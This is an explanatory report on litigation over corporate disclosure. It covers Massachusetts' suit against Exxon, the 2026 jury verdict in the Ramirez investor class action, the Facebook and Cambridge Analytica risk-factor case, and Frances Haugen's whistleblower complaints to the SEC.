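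For its investor claims, the state relies mainly on that regulation, alleging that the missing facts would have influenced decisions to buy, sell, hold or price Exxon's securities. For its consumer claims, it also relies on stricter rules for advertising. Under those rules, an advertisement can be deceptive as a whole even if every statement in it is literally true, and a seller is in violation if it should have known that an important claim could mislead people. The test is whether an advertisement could deceive a reasonable buyer, so the state doesn't have to prove that any particular driver believed it.

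Chapter 93A is also stricter about nondisclosure than Rule 10b-5(b) is after *Macquarie*, because a company can violate it by failing to disclose something. In 2021 Exxon argued that the state was suing over a "pure omission", for which it could not be liable. The trial court did not accept this argument, according to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp*.

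If a company knew or should have known that it was breaking the law, the court can impose a penalty of up to $5,000 for each violation. It can also order the company to stop, compensate consumers and pay the state's legal costs. The size of the penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. The state wants to count every misleading statement to a Massachusetts investor or consumer, and every sale of securities to a Massachusetts investor. Exxon could owe the $1.6 billion that New York sought if the court counted 320,000 violations, which is conceivable for a company with hundreds of service stations in the state. But Exxon, which was worth about $343 billion in 2019, would owe at most $250,000 in penalties if a judge found fifty misleading reports and advertisements and counted each one once.

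### How Exxon delayed the case

Healey's office opened its investigation in April 2016 with a civil investigative demand for documents, which works like a subpoena but does not require the state to sue first. In June Exxon sued in federal court in Texas and state court in Massachusetts to block the demand. Fortune (2017) reported that a Massachusetts judge, Heidi Brieger, refused to excuse Exxon from handing over the documents. The state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, upheld her decision in April 2018, and the US Supreme Court declined to hear Exxon's appeal in January 2019.

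Exxon still produced nothing. It had another appeal pending in federal court, and as late as October 2021 it was citing that appeal as a reason to withhold its documents, according to the Attorney General's Office. When Healey sued, an Exxon spokesman told The Washington Times that her office had not "gathered one piece of evidence from the company". Her office had no evidence from Exxon only because the company had refused for three years to provide any. Her lawyers had worked from documents that journalists had published or that the lawyers had obtained in other ways.

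Exxon next moved the suit to federal court. In March 2020 a federal judge sent it back, and he later wrote that the suit relied on "mundane theories of fraud" (quoted in Law360's *Massachusetts v. Exxon Mobil Corporation*). Exxon then asked the state court to dismiss the case, arguing that the state had no valid claim and that the suit violated Massachusetts's anti-SLAPP law. A SLAPP, or "strategic lawsuit against public participation", is a suit meant to silence critics. The law lets a judge dismiss a suit early if it targets people for petitioning the government, as when a developer sues residents who object to a building permit.

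Exxon argued that even its shareholder reports were a form of petitioning, because they were likely to reach regulators and voters. Justice Karen Green rejected both motions in June 2021. In the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Memorandum of Decision and Order on Defendant's Special Motion to Dismiss* (2021), she agreed that some of the statements in the complaint were protected petitioning, but Exxon had to show that an entire claim was based solely on petitioning. Its reports seemed to her to be aimed at persuading investors to buy or keep its shares. She added that the anti-SLAPP law protects only statements, so it could not cover Exxon's alleged failures to disclose.

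On May 24, 2022, the Supreme Judicial Court upheld the result on the simpler ground that the anti-SLAPP law does not apply to the attorney general's enforcement suits. Future defendants in Massachusetts therefore cannot use that law to delay such suits, as Exxon had done for almost a year.

The parties also argued about discovery, which could now proceed. In July 2024 the court denied most of Exxon's requests, including one for a wind developer's internal papers. In April 2025 it ordered the consulting firm McKinsey to give the state two documents from its work for Exxon, including notes of interviews with Exxon's lawyers about the company's risks. Exxon claimed they were confidential legal communications. The court disagreed because Exxon had not shown that it needed McKinsey's business advice to consult its lawyers. Under this reasoning, a company cannot always keep a frank assessment of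 its risks secret by having lawyers contribute to it.

### The dispute over fifty years of questions

In early 2026 Exxon asked the court to limit depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath before trial. The state wanted to ask about hundreds of topics, some going back nearly fifty years. Exxon called this a "massive fishing expedition", according to *Exxon Rips Mass. AG For Greenwash 'Fishing Expedition'* (Manganis, April 2026).

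Exxon has a point, because the state alleges violations only since about 2012 and many of the people who worked on climate research in the 1970s must have retired or died. But the state says Exxon deceived consumers by not disclosing what it had long known about its products, and the state can hardly prove this without asking what Exxon knew. If the judge excludes the older topics, the case will lose much of what distinguishes it from New York's.

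In late October 2026, the Climate Litigation Database listed no ruling on this dispute, and its latest entries were from April. A second database, Ecolex, has a Supreme Judicial Court entry dated July 6, 2026, *Commonwealth v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2026), but this is almost certainly the court's 2022 anti-SLAPP ruling. The entry has the same docket number, SJC-13211, and the Climate Litigation Database lists no later decision by that court. The case therefore appeared to still be in discovery.

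### What has become public

The argument over depositions did bring out some new evidence. To show the judge why its questions were relevant, the state included previously undisclosed documents and testimony in its April filing. They attracted little attention until October, when Inside Climate News covered them in Kusnetz's *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* (2026). The climate advocate Regunberg (2026), in *New documents show just how much Exxon knew*, described three of them:

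- Joseph Weissman had worked as a scientist on Exxon's programme to make fuel from algae. The state's lawyers asked him about a 2018 press release that presented the fuel as a climate solution Exxon would soon produce on a large scale. He testified that all its clauses were "patently false", and added, "I told them so."
- An internal memo gave an aim of Exxon's publicity as making consumers believe that the company was "committed to helping solve climate change".
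- A 1992 paper predicted that thinner ice in the Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska and Canada, would make drilling there "easier and less costly".

Weissman's testimony is the most damaging because he says he told Exxon that a specific, fairly recent public statement was false. But it is one scientist's opinion, quoted by an opponent of the oil industry, and Exxon's managers may have heard more hopeful views from others. The 1992 paper adds less, because the state had already alleged in 2019 that Exxon used climate models to plan its operations while casting doubt on them in public.

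Seven years of litigation have made little public. New York's suit went from complaint to judgment in fourteen months, and the trial made scores of internal documents public. In the Massachusetts case, the public account of what Exxon knew in the 1970s and 1980s still comes largely from the journalists who uncovered it in 2015. The state now has far more of Exxon's papers than it did in 2019, but both sides agreed to the Massachusetts Superior Court's *Confidentiality Stipulation and Protective Order*, which governs all documents and testimony from discovery. The public will probably not see most of the important documents unless the case goes to trial.

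### Is consumer law the better route?

A consumer claim does not require a misled investor or a fall in the share price, the two things New York lacked. It also gives more weight to public safety, because customers may care about a danger that would never cost the company any money. It can also be brought against companies that have sold no shares to the public. States have brought consumer claims against Meta and OpenAI as well.

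Connecticut relied on consumer law alone when it sued Exxon in 2020. On November 26, 2025, Judge John Farley rejected all of Exxon's motions to strike the state's claims, allowing the case to move into discovery. According to the advocacy group Center for Climate Integrity's *Connecticut Wins Major Ruling Against Exxon, Sending Climate Deception Case Toward Trial* (2025), the state wants Exxon to give up profits, pay towards the costs of climate change and disclose its internal climate research. If Connecticut wins that last demand, the judgment will require Exxon to disclose the research, and the public will not have to rely on the documents lawyers use in court.

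A state that sues for consumers has to show that the missing information mattered to them. Massachusetts argues that drivers who knew what Exxon knew might have driven less, bought electric cars or switched to another brand. It points out that shoppers stopped buying aerosol sprays that damaged the ozone layer. The comparison is not very close, because those shoppers could buy a harmless deodorant instead, whereas every brand of petrol produces carbon dioxide. Exxon can also argue that most drivers already knew this.

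The claims about specific products look stronger, because Exxon was telling customers that its fuel was better for the environment, but they still depend on the details of the advertising. Legal Newsline reported that Exxon accused the state's lawyers of showing a witness a photograph of a Synergy sign with the long disclaimer at the bottom cropped out. A court that judges an advertisement as a whole would have to consider the disclaimer, although it might also ask how many drivers read it.

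A consumer-law claim also depends on the company selling to consumers. Massachusetts courts had authority over the advertising claims because Exxon had a network of branded service stations in the state. A state would have much weaker grounds for such a claim against a company that sold only to a few large businesses.

### Exxon's objections

Free speech is probably the best of Exxon's objections. Green left the question open in 2021, though Legal Reader quotes her as writing that the First Amendment protects commercial speech only if it "is not misleading". On that view, a false claim about petrol has no protection, but an essay on energy policy is different, even if a company pays a newspaper to print it. Exxon told the appeals court that its alleged omissions were really a "refusal to adopt the Commonwealth's preferred viewpoints on climate change". This argument is strongest against the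 greenwashing claim, because image advertisements often mix salesmanship with political opinion. It is weaker against the investor claims, since a report to shareholders about the company's reserves is more clearly commercial.

Exxon's claim that Healey was punishing it for its views on climate policy has mostly failed in court. Exxon had some success at first, when a federal judge in Texas ordered her to answer questions from its lawyers, as SEJ's *Exxon Wins Latest Legal Round in Climate Fight With Mass. AG* recounts. But after the case moved to New York, another federal judge dismissed it in 2018 and called Exxon's account of the attorneys general's motives a "wild stretch of logic". A federal appeals court ended that suit in March 2022, Insurance Journal (2022) reported, without deciding whether the accusation was true. The Massachusetts trial court has since barred Exxon from arguing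 in its defense that the state singled it out.

Exxon continued its argument in 2025 by suing Massachusetts for records on whether the state had followed its own climate law. In July 2026 a judge refused to revive Exxon's constitutional claims in that case, which he called "over-litigated", according to Law360's *Judge Blocks Exxon's Due Process Claims In Records Suit*. It is still reasonable to worry that officials could misuse Chapter 93A against an unpopular company, because it lets an elected official write the regulations, choose the target and sue without finding a victim. But an attorney general with political motives can still be right that an advertisement was false, and a court can check whether it was.

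The greatest threat to these suits now comes from federal law. Exxon argued in Connecticut that federal law bars state and local governments from suing over greenhouse gas emissions. Farley rejected this because the suit sought to remedy "unfair and deceptive marketing practices" (Clark, 2025, *Exxon bid to dismiss Connecticut climate lawsuit fails*). In October 2026, however, the US Supreme Court heard *Suncor v. Boulder*, in which a Colorado city is suing Exxon and another oil company over damage from climate change and their alleged deception about it. If the companies win on the ground that states cannot make them pay for the effects of worldwide emissions, Connecticut could lose its claim for climate costs. Massachusetts would have less to lose because it seeks penalties for misleading statements. The oil industry is also lobbying Congress for a law to protect it from climate suits,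 and a broad enough law could stop both cases before trial.

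## Investor class actions and the 2026 Exxon verdict

Exxon's shareholders brought their own case over the company's carbon costs, *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil*, and lost before a federal jury in Dallas on May 14, 2026. It was a class action, in which one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought a company's shares during a certain period. Investors usually sue as a group under Rule 10b-5 because few of them lose enough to justify the cost of suing alone. They don't have to wait for a state official to act, but their lawyers may not see any internal documents for years, and most suits end before the public sees many.

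### The stages of a class action

A class action usually begins with bad news and a fall in the share price. An investor who lost money files a complaint, often within days. The court then appoints a lead plaintiff, such as a pension fund. The lead plaintiff's lawyers write a fuller complaint, and the company asks the judge to dismiss it.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 makes it hard for a case to get past this stage. Congress passed it out of concern that lawyers were suing after any large fall in a stock's price in the hope of a settlement. A complaint must identify each misleading statement, explain why it was misleading, and give specific facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The judge compares the investors' account of what executives were thinking with the innocent explanations, and the case can continue only if the investors' account is at least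 as convincing, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2026).

The act also halts discovery until the court denies the motion to dismiss, so investors have to describe the executives' state of mind before they can demand any emails.

| Stage | What happens | Who sees the company's internal documents | In the Exxon case |
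|---|---|---|---|
| Price fall | Bad news comes out | Only people with leaks, or government investigators | October 28, 2016 |
| Complaint | Investors sue | The same | November 2016; fuller version July 2017 |
| Motion to dismiss | The judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would amount to fraud | The same, because of the halt | August 2018 |
| Discovery | Each side hands over documents and questions witnesses | The investors' lawyers, usually under a confidentiality order | After August 2018 |
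| Class certification | The judge decides whether investors can sue as a group | The lawyers; the public sees what the parties file openly or the judge quotes | August 2023 |
| Summary judgment | The judge asks whether there is enough evidence for a trial | The same | Spring 2026 |
| Settlement or trial | The parties agree on a payment, or a jury decides | After a settlement, mostly still the lawyers; at a trial, the public sees the evidence used in open court | April 27 to May 14, 2026 |

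To get past a motion to dismiss, investors' lawyers often depend on documents that someone else has obtained. The pension fund that led the Exxon case took most of its carbon allegations from a June 2017 court filing in which New York set out its evidence. Other investors sued Facebook using documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Class actions are therefore better at following up a revelation than at producing one.

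In May 2026 a magistrate judge in Texas held that the halt did not apply while a company was seeking judgment on the pleadings, a request to decide a case from the complaint and the company's answer alone. A&O Shearman's *Fifth Circuit Securities Litigation Quarterly* (2026) reports the ruling, which came in a suit that was not a class action.

Few cases go to trial. The D&O Diary's *Rare Securities Suit Trial Results in Defense Verdict in ExxonMobil Case* (2026) counts more than 7,000 securities class actions since the start of 1996 and about 30 trials, or roughly one in 230. The rest were dismissed or settled, apart from those still in progress.

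Some investors learn more than others before they settle. Investors in DZS, a telecoms equipment maker, agreed to settle for $2.9 million after both sides had finished their written arguments on the motion to dismiss. The halt on discovery was probably still in force, so they may never have seen the company's files. Investors in Cassava Sciences, a drug developer, got as far as class certification and settled for $31.25 million in June 2026, nearly five years after suing. Their lawyers had a chance to study internal documents, but without a trial most of them will probably stay private.

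### How the share price replaces reliance

Rule 10b-5 requires an investor to have relied on the misleading statement. If thousands of people each had to prove that they had read a certain page of an annual report, a judge could not try their claims together. The Supreme Court solved this problem in *Basic v. Levinson*, its 1988 decision about merger denials, by adopting the fraud-on-the-market theory. In an efficient market, where many informed traders react quickly to news, the share price reflects all public information, including any lies. Courts therefore presume that anyone who bought at that price relied on the lie indirectly.

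In the earlier chemicals company example, the engineers' estimate would lower the value of each $40 share by about 40 cents. If the company has publicly stated a much lower risk, everyone who buys at $40 pays about 40 cents too much, even if they never read the annual report.

To use the presumption, a class must show that the statement was public, that the market was efficient, and that its members bought after the statement was made and before the truth came out. It must also eventually prove that the statement was material. Under a 2021 Supreme Court decision involving Goldman Sachs, the company can defeat the presumption by persuading the judge that the statement probably had no effect on the price.

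Under that decision, judges must also consider how general the statement was. Investors had sued Goldman over broad assurances about how it managed conflicts of interest. When the case returned to the appeals court in 2023, the judges ruled that the investors could not proceed as a class, partly because the statements were too generic, as the law firm Bracewell (2023) explains. It is therefore harder for investors to bring a class action against a company that says only that it takes safety seriously than against one that gives a figure.

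New York had lost partly because no investor testified to being misled. With the presumption, a class doesn't need such testimony, but its case depends even more on the share price.

### The carbon claims fail

On October 28, 2016, Exxon announced that it might have to cut nearly 20% from its proved reserves, the oil and gas it could extract profitably at recent prices. Its shares fell by more than $2. Ten days later Pedro Ramirez, who had bought shares that year, sued in federal court in Texas. He alleged that Exxon had concealed internal reports on climate risk and used an inaccurate carbon price to value some of its projects.

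A Pittsburgh pension fund, the Greater Pennsylvania Carpenters Fund, took over as lead plaintiff. Its 186-page complaint made three main accusations:

- Exxon had misled investors about its proxy cost of carbon.
- It had hidden losses at the Kearl mine and overstated its proved reserves.
- It should have written down the value of its natural gas assets in the Rocky Mountains as prices collapsed.

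Exxon answered the first accusation by arguing, as it later did in New York, that the fund had confused two different costs. In August 2018 Judge Ed Kinkeade ruled that this was a factual dispute he could not settle from the complaint. He found enough evidence of scienter in the allegations to let almost the whole case continue. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corp*, the allegations included claims that Exxon's management committee regularly received detailed information on carbon costs, and that the company wanted to protect its AAA credit rating before borrowing $12 billion.

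The case then slowed down. After winning in New York in 2019, Exxon asked Kinkeade to reconsider, but he refused in March 2022 without giving reasons. He did not rule on class certification until August 2023, in *Ramirez v. Exxon Mobil Corporation et al* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2023).

The fund said some of the truth had reached the market on seven dates. Exxon's expert, Allen Ferrell, who had also testified in New York, tested all seven with event studies. Three of the dates involved press coverage of state investigations. The shares did not fall significantly on two of them. On the third, January 20, 2016, the shares had fallen significantly by the end of the day, as in New York's event study. But the *Los Angeles Times* article about California's investigation had appeared at 3 a.m. New York time, and Ferrell found no significant fall when the market opened.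 Kinkeade agreed that traders in such a closely watched company would have reacted to a short article by then.

The fund also relied on Exxon's disappointing results of July 29, 2016. Exxon's shares fell that morning. Its subsidiary Imperial Oil, which owned about 71% of Kearl, had published its own results five minutes earlier, but Imperial's shares had not fallen significantly. Analysts blamed Exxon's results mainly on wildfires in Canada and unrest in Nigeria. Kinkeade also rejected two dates in January 2017, largely because the market already knew about the problems.

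Only the October 28, 2016 date survived. Exxon claimed that investors could already have worked out from its competitors' announced write-downs that its reserves were in trouble. Kinkeade doubted this, because Exxon's announcement had surprised analysts and Exxon's shares had not reacted to the competitors' news.

For the carbon claims, the fund argued that Exxon would have cut its reserves sooner if it had used its published proxy cost, so the October announcement had partly revealed that deception too. But the announcement did not mention the proxy cost, and almost no analyst connected the two. Kinkeade wrote that Ferrell's evidence supported Exxon's claim that "the market did not care" about the state investigations, and he refused to certify a class for the carbon claims. Investors could still have sued individually, but few had lost enough to make it worthwhile.

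This ruling is reasonable on the evidence, because analysts' reports supported the same conclusion as the share price. Ferrell sampled 480 reports, of which only six discussed New York's investigation, and none of the six treated it as a reason to change a price target. But event studies can easily miss a real effect of about 1%, like the one in the chemicals example, and 1% of Exxon's value in 2019 was more than $3 billion. A judge who treats the lack of a significant fall as proof that investors didn't care could therefore end a case about hidden information worth billions of dollars.

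### What the jury decided

The remaining class consisted of people who had bought Exxon shares between February 24 and October 28, 2016. They sought about $3 billion from Exxon and three former executives: chief executive Rex Tillerson, chief financial officer Andrew Swiger, and controller David Rosenthal. Kinkeade denied Exxon's request for summary judgment, and the trial began on April 27, 2026.

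The jury had to decide, for each of three statements in Exxon's 2015 annual report, whether the investors had proved their Rule 10b-5 claim. The jury's answers are from A&O Shearman's summary, and the arguments in the middle column are from the fund's complaint.

| Statement in the annual report | Why the investors said it was misleading | Jury's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Proved reserves at Kearl | Oil prices were so low that Exxon would almost certainly have to remove these reserves by the end of 2016 | Not proved against any defendant |
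| Average production prices and costs at Kearl | The figures implied that Exxon's Canadian oil sands had earned $5.87 a barrel in 2015, but they were losing money by mid-November | Not proved against any defendant |
| Earnings that included no write-down of the Rocky Mountain gas assets | Gas prices had fallen so far that Exxon should have tested the assets and recorded a loss | Not proved against any defendant |

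The fund alleged that the statement about prices and costs was a half-truth. It accepted that the average for the year was accurate, but argued that giving the average without disclosing the recent losses misled investors. The fund also argued that the annual report's warning about reserves was too weak. The report said that some oil sands "could temporarily not qualify as proved reserves" if low prices lasted, which the fund considered inadequate given how likely that outcome was.

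The investors also said Exxon had made the statements partly to avoid a credit downgrade and borrow more cheaply, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), the consulting firm that supported Ferrell's work.

Exxon's lawyers concentrated on intent, which New York had not needed to prove. In interviews for *Three Firms. One Trial Team. $3 Billion on the Line* (Todd, 2026), they said they had wanted the jury to judge the honesty of Exxon's staff rather than the details of its accounting. Their witnesses had worked at Exxon for a combined 386 years. The lead lawyer, Tom Melsheimer, used the word "hindsight" nearly twenty times in his closing argument. He said in *Dallas Jury Clears ExxonMobil in Securities Fraud Case* (Shrake, 2026) that the investors had no email or other document showing that anyone had falsified a number or changed a calculation to get a certain result.

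The jurors deliberated for less than four hours, according to *ExxonMobil Wins Complete Defense Verdict in Rare Securities Class Action Jury Trial* (2026), an account by Paul, Weiss, one of Exxon's law firms. Kinkeade later denied the investors a new trial, according to *K&S Obtains Complete Defense Verdict on Behalf of Exxon* (2026), an announcement by King & Spalding, which also represented Exxon.

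Bloomberg Law's *ExxonMobil Wins at Securities Trial Over Downturn Accounting* (2026) reports that the jury found the investors had failed to prove misrepresentations. Exxon's lawyers went further, calling the verdict a "complete vindication" and saying the jury had confirmed that the company's disclosures were accurate. The investors' failure to prove their case does not establish that every statement was true. If each question put to the jury covered the whole Rule 10b-5 claim, as A&O Shearman's summary suggests, some jurors may have doubted a figure but believed that nobody meant to deceive.

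The verdict is also weak evidence on whether Exxon misled investors over climate change, because the jury did not rule on the proxy cost. The D&O Diary noted that climate change was a major part of the original complaint but did not seem to be a focus at the trial. The trial was mainly about whether Exxon had followed accounting rules when oil and gas prices collapsed.

### Warning of a risk that has already happened

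Exxon's warning about its reserves concerned something that had not happened yet. A warning that something "could" happen is more likely to mislead if it already has. This issue is central to an investor class action against Facebook, now called Meta.

In 2014 about 270,000 people installed a Facebook personality quiz made by Aleksandr Kogan, a professor at Cambridge University. The quiz also collected information about their friends, and Kogan's company sold some of the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. The firm used the data of tens of millions of people to build psychological profiles of American voters. *The Guardian* reported this in December 2015. Facebook told the firm to delete the data, and the firm said it had.

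In its annual report for 2016, Facebook warned that "improper access to or disclosure of our data or user data" could harm its reputation and business, but it did not mention Cambridge Analytica. In March 2018 the press reported that Cambridge Analytica had kept Facebook users' data and used it for Donald Trump's presidential campaign. Facebook's shares fell nearly 7% on the next trading day and a further 2.5% the day after.

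Judge Edward Davila dismissed the investors' suit three times. He reasoned that the warnings had not misled anyone because the misuse was already public, according to The D&O Diary's *Ninth Circuit Revives in Part Facebook Privacy Related Suit* (2023). The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, said his reasoning "overlooks the reality of what Facebook knew". It followed its 2021 decision about Google's parent company, Alphabet. The court's ruling, *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023), lets investors sue if a company warns that a risk could occur when it already has.

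The Washington Legal Foundation (2025), a group that supported Facebook in court, objects that risk factors are about the future and that reasonable investors do not read them as a history of the company. This is fair for ordinary events. A supermarket's warning that theft could reduce its profits doesn't imply that nobody has ever stolen from it. But investors would be much less likely to assume that a company had already had a problem on the scale of Cambridge Analytica, so a warning that treats such an event as only a possibility after it has happened misleads them about the company's position.

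Appeals courts disagree about when companies must disclose past incidents in their risk factors. Facebook described three approaches in its petition to the U.S. Supreme Court, as summarised in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024). One court never requires disclosure, six require it if the company knows the incident will harm its business, and the Ninth Circuit, Facebook said, went further than any of them. The Supreme Court heard the case in November 2024, but sixteen days later it dismissed the appeal in one sentence without deciding it. The Ninth Circuit's rule therefore still applies in California, where many technology companies are based.

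Back in the trial court, the investors filed a new complaint in July 2025, and Davila ruled on it on February 27, 2026. He let them pursue their claims about the risk factors and about Facebook's promises that users controlled their data. Employees' messages supported the allegation that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, and Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, had known that Cambridge Analytica held more than 40 million profiles. Davila did not let the investors revive their theory that the executives also knew Cambridge Analytica had kept using the data after promising to delete it.

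Facebook had argued that nobody would try to deceive the market through risk factors "buried in a voluminous SEC filing drafted by lawyers". Davila answered that these filings exist to inform the market. If other judges agree, companies will have more reason to check their standard warnings against what their staff know.

In March 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Meta Stuck With Part of Investors’ Cambridge Analytica Lawsuit* (2026) described the latest reported development, Davila's ruling. In 2025, seven years after the scandal, he had declined to lift the halt on discovery. Even so, the investors said their new complaint included facts "learned through discovery", presumably in another case. The public *Fourth Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2025) alleges, for instance, that Facebook first rejected Kogan's quiz for taking data it did not need, then overrode that decision.

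### Is everything securities fraud?

The financial columnist Matt Levine popularised the phrase "everything is securities fraud" to describe suits like this one. Almost any misconduct can lower a company's share price when it becomes public, and investors can then claim the company should have told them about it. Lawyers call suits that follow a scandal or disaster "event-driven". Critics argue that these suits turn other people's injuries into shareholder claims, and that the money mostly moves from one group of shareholders to another.

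Suppose, for example, that investors buy 250 million of the chemicals company's one billion shares for 40 cents too much each, and still hold them when the truth comes out. Together they have overpaid by $100 million, which the people who sold them the shares normally keep. If the company compensates the buyers in full, the payment costs its shareholders 10 cents a share. The buyers own a quarter of the company, so they bear $25 million of the cost, and the other shareholders bear $75 million even though they deceived nobody. The lawyers take a share of the payment, and the city whose water is at risk receives nothing.

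A pension fund with shares in many companies will sometimes be among the buyers and sometimes among the other shareholders, so over time it may gain little from these suits. The Carpenters Fund does not seem to have been closely involved in its case against Exxon. When Exxon's lawyers questioned the fund's representative, he could not say whether the suit had anything to do with climate change, or name any defendant besides Exxon. Kinkeade still accepted the fund as lead plaintiff, because the representative understood the basic claim and had spent at least sixty hours on the case.

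Defenders reply that the main purpose of these suits is to deter concealment. A company that expects to pay for hiding a danger has a reason to disclose it, whoever receives the money. Executives who misled the market may also be among the sellers who profit. The investors in the Facebook case allege that Zuckerberg sold more than $5.2 billion of shares during the period the suit covers, although Davila did not rely on those sales in finding enough evidence of intent.

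The deterrence argument is sound in principle, but deterrence works best when the hidden risk could cost the company a large share of its value. Facebook's shares fell far enough in March 2018 to give investors an obvious loss to sue over. If a danger would mostly harm outsiders, revealing it may barely move the share price, so the company has little to fear from a class action. Deterrence is also weaker when the company or its insurer pays, rather than the executives who made the decision.

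The few trials also don't show whether most of these suits have merit. The D&O Diary suggests that investors would file fewer suits if more of them went to trial, but the results in 2026 were mixed. Exxon was one of two companies or investors to win outright that spring, while a jury in March found partly against Elon Musk over his purchase of Twitter. Exxon was also an unusual defendant because, according to its lawyers, it never seriously considered settling.

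The suits can also produce evidence that others can use, as their defenders say, but the two cases show how slow and unpredictable this is. The Exxon trial put hundreds of exhibits before a jury, but only ten years after the annual report in question, when the climate claims were no longer part of the case. The Facebook investors published useful allegations about internal decisions while the halt was still blocking discovery in their own case. Both suits also depended on investors being able to act as a group, which a company may be able to prevent by requiring each investor to arbitrate alone.

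## Frances Haugen's complaints to the SEC about Facebook

In 2021 Frances Haugen, a data scientist and product manager at Facebook, copied a large collection of the company's internal research and gave it to the SEC. She complained that Facebook, which renamed itself Meta that October, had misled investors about the harm its products did. Investors' lawyers usually have to wait years for documents like these, but an employee can disclose them before anyone has sued.

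Five years later, the SEC has taken no publicly known action against the company over her complaints. But Haugen also gave the documents to the *Wall Street Journal* and to Congress. State attorneys general began investigating after the *Journal* published its articles, and in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay the states up to $17 billion.

### How the SEC whistleblower programme works

Congress created the SEC's whistleblower programme in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, passed in response to the financial crisis. Any individual can send the SEC a tip about a possible violation of securities law, whether or not they work for the company. People who want to stay anonymous can file through a lawyer. The SEC must withhold any information that could reasonably reveal a whistleblower's identity, with exceptions such as when it has to hand over evidence in a court case.

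The SEC pays whistleblowers whose information leads to a successful enforcement action with more than $1 million in monetary sanctions. To qualify, they must come forward before investigators ask, with original information from their own knowledge or analysis. Whistleblowers share 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects, so if it collected a $20 million penalty, they would receive a total of $2 million to $6 million. The SEC pays less to people who took part in the wrongdoing or waited too long to report it.

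Dodd-Frank also bars employers from firing, demoting or harassing someone for reporting to the SEC. An employee who wins a retaliation suit can get their job back with double the lost pay. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC. An employee who tells only a manager has to rely on other laws.

Most technology companies require their staff to sign confidentiality agreements, which are another obstacle to whistleblowing. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from contacting the agency about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce such an agreement. A contract's wording alone can break the rule. In 2015 the engineering company KBR paid $130,000 because it had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement threatening discipline if they discussed the interviews without permission.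 The SEC knew of nobody whom the statement had stopped from contacting the agency. Whistleblowers invoked the rule in 2024 against OpenAI's employee agreements. However, the rule protects only communication with the SEC, so it would not help an employee who gave documents to a newspaper.

Few tips to the SEC end in an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 tips in the year to September 2025, about 12,000 of them from two people. Whistleblowers classed only 11% of the tips as about companies' disclosures and finances, the category closest to Haugen's complaints. The agency awarded more than $60 million to 48 people that year and turned down 275. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024) lists awards of over $255 million to 47 people the year before, with about $98 million going to two of them.

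Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC rejected all 24 claims it decided in the last three months of 2025, the first quarter of its 2026 fiscal year. Whistleblower Network News later found that the agency had awarded more than $88 million to 25 people by August 2026. The totals depend so heavily on a few large cases that they reveal little about how the SEC treats a typical tip.

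### What Haugen did with the documents

Haugen copied tens of thousands of pages before she left Facebook in May 2021, including internal research reports, presentations and memos. Investors later alleged that any employee could read the company's research on teenagers, which would explain how one person could collect so much.

Whistleblower Aid, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, filed Haugen's complaints with the SEC. CBS News' *Whistleblower* places the filing in September 2021, when she was still anonymous. That month the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the "Facebook Files", a series of articles based on her documents. She revealed her name on the television programme *60 Minutes* on October 3. CBS published eight of the complaints on October 4, and she testified to a Senate committee on October 5. Congress received redacted copies of the documents, which a group of other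 news organisations then obtained and reported on.

Each complaint quoted Facebook's public statements, compared them with the internal documents, and alleged "material misrepresentations and omissions". Hendrix (2021) lists political division, teenagers' mental health and human trafficking among the subjects. Other complaints concerned hate speech, lenient treatment of famous users, and the size of the audience that Facebook sold to advertisers. Two more, on misinformation about climate change and Covid-19, became public in February 2022.

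### Instagram and teenagers

One of Haugen's complaints alleged that Facebook had misled investors and the public about how Instagram and Facebook affected teenagers' mental and physical health. The complaint was only five pages long, according to Just Security, a law and policy website.

*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024), a ruling in an investor suit based on the same documents, describes Facebook's research on how Instagram affected young users. Facebook's staff had written that Instagram made body image worse for one in three teenage girls. In the research, 14% of American boys said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. In a 2019 study, teenage girls said it worsened thoughts of suicide and self-injury.

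Facebook's executives had given a milder account in public. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in March 2021 that the research he had seen suggested social apps could benefit mental health when people used them to connect with others. When asked about teenage girls, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, described the research findings as "bi-directional", with small positive and negative effects.

Facebook replied that the *Journal* had misrepresented the research. The one-in-three figure covered only girls who said they had problems with body image, and some of the other findings came from just 40 teenagers. The company had asked about twelve problems, including loneliness and anxiety. For every problem except body image, it said, girls who had the problem were more likely to say that Instagram helped than that it made things worse.

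These are fair criticisms of how people used the figures. A third of the girls who feel bad about their bodies is a smaller group than a third of all girls, and a survey of what teenagers believe cannot establish that Instagram caused their distress. But the reply is a weaker answer to a complaint of fraud, which depends on whether Facebook described its research honestly. Someone who heard only that the effects were small in both directions would not have guessed that a third of the girls with body image problems blamed Instagram for making them worse. They could not have checked either, because Facebook released two of the slide presentations, with its own notes added, only after the *Journal* had quoted them.

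### Hate speech and duplicate accounts

Facebook's public figures on hate speech were much more favorable than its internal ones. In 2021 Facebook said publicly that it detected about 97% of the hate speech it removed before any user reported it. An internal report from March 2021 estimated that the company might take action on "as little as 3-5% of hate" on Facebook, and on about 0.6% of posts involving violence and incitement.

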